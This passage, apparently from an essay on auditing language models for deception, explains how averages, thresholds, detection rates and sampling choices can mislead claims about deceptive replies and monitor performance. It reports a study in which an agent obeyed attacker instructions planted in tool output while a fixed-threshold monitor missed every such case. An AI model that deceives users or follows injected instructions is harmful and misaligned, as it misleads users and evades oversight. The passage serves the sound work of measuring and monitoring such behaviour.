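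The opposite mistake is to describe a two-state concept by its average. Suppose 242 of 10,000 replies switch from honest to deceptive, their scores each rise by 5, and the other replies don't change. The average score rises by 0.12, and a report might say that the model has become slightly more deceptive. A reader might then decide that so small a rise is tolerable and never ask which replies caused it.

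Auditors can also mistake confidence for severity. For the two groups in the example, the same method as before gives log-odds of 5(s − 2.5) − 3.7 that a reply with score s is deceptive.

| Score | Probability that the reply is deceptive |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 23% |
| 3.5 | 79% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 6 | Above 99.99% |

The reply scoring 6 is no more deceptive than the one scoring 4, and the extra 2 points barely raise the auditor's confidence. If staff have time to read only the top 50 replies, they will see the 50 clearest cases, which may not be the worst.

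"Deception fell by half" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose that before a fix, raters give 200 of 10,000 replies a deception rating of 8 out of 10 and the rest a 0. The fix could leave 100 replies at 8, or all 200 at 4. The average rating falls from 0.16 to 0.08 either way, but the first outcome halves the number of users who get a seriously misleading reply, while the second gives the same number of users a milder one.

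Halving the frequency of deceptive replies may also help a regular user less than it seems to. If 2.4% of replies are deceptive and they occur independently, someone who gives the model 100 tasks has a 91% chance of getting at least one deceptive reply. At 1.2%, the chance is still 70%.

The same ambiguity affects steering, where, as with the averaged steps described earlier, a halved average could come from either kind of change.

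### Is a working detector enough?

An auditor might argue that it doesn't matter whether the concept is graded or binary as long as the detector works. A smoke alarm is useful even to someone who doesn't know whether it measures the amount of smoke or only its presence.

For some purposes, this is right. A ranking is enough for choosing which transcripts staff should read. And if a company has labelled replies that are typical of how people use its current model, it can measure how many deceptive ones the monitor catches. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) take this approach to harmful content in *Safety Beyond the Interface*. Their probes, which use yes-or-no labels, caught between 81% and 99% of harmful examples on three datasets, though they note that real deployments may need finer-grained risk scores.

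However, a detection rate applies to a particular mix of cases, and whether it holds for another mix depends on the reading. Suppose deception is an amount, and mild, moderate and severe cases raise a reply's average score by 1, 2 and 4. With the threshold at 2.33, the monitor catches 9% of mild cases, 37% of moderate ones and 95% of severe ones. If the test set contains only severe cases, the company will report a 95% detection rate for a monitor that misses 91% of mild cases. If deception instead has two states, mild and severe cases have the same average score, and the 95% rate should hold for both.

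A detector can also seem to work until someone fixes its threshold in advance. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B in tasks where the output of a tool contained an attacker's instructions. A monitor read the activations just after the agent had processed this output and predicted whether the agent would obey. Its AUROC was 0.922. But with a threshold chosen beforehand to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% in two related monitors. (Gao had required at least 40 such cases and therefore describes the evidence as insufficient.)

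The false alarm rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or tasks. Gao treats a task as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts sets off the monitor. If each safe attempt independently has a 5% chance of doing so, a task with ten safe attempts has a 40% chance of being counted as a false alarm. A company could report either figure as its false alarm rate.

So the reply works for a fixed model, a fixed threshold and a representative set of labelled cases. Audits usually make broader claims about how a concept has changed, such as that one version of a model is safer than the last or that a fix has halved a problem. The same flag rate can support very different claims about that change.

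### Reporting that holds under either reading

An auditor often won't know whether a concept is graded or binary. A report can still be useful if it lets readers check its conclusions under both readings.

For the invented audit, the company should publish the distribution of scores before and after the update, along with the scores of its stored reference replies under both versions of the model. A table like the one at the start of this section would be enough. The distribution can be misread where scores are tightly packed, as in AgentDecept, because a small shift in all of them could look like many replies switching on. Running the same texts through both versions avoids this confusion by showing how far each score moved.

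The company should also report counts at several thresholds chosen before seeing the results, and explain why it chose each one and whether it is a policy or an estimate of a boundary. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* applies the same distinction to psychiatry, where the cut-off for treating a continuous trait has to come from criteria outside the diagnosis, such as which patients benefit from treatment.

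Strict thresholds require many harmless cases. Suppose an auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases and wants 95% confidence that no more than 1% of all such cases score above it. Then 0.99 to the power of m must be below 0.05, which requires at least 299 cases. A 5% limit requires 59, and a 10% limit requires 29. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 harmless cases were available, so the procedure set no threshold.

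Test items should include intermediate cases. For deception, these could be reports on the same playlist task that leave out one, three or all ten of the abandoned removals, each rated by people for how misleading it is. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) warn that sampling only extreme groups can distort effect sizes and reliability. For example, if a score and a rating correlate at 0.30 over the full range, keeping only the top and bottom quarters of the scores raises the correlation to about 0.39. Intermediate items would also show whether the monitor's detection rate falls as the deception becomes milder.

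Finally, the company should sample several replies to each prompt. Suppose it runs 1,000 prompts ten times each, and 240 of the 10,000 replies are deceptive. They might all come from 24 prompts that produce a deceptive reply every time. Or every prompt might have a 2.4% chance of producing one on each attempt. About 216 prompts would then produce at least one deceptive reply, and almost none would produce more than three. In the first case, staff can look for what the 24 prompts have in common and test a fix on them. In the second, no prompt is especially risky, and rerunning the ones that failed would mostly produce honest replies, which staff could easily mistake for a successful fix.
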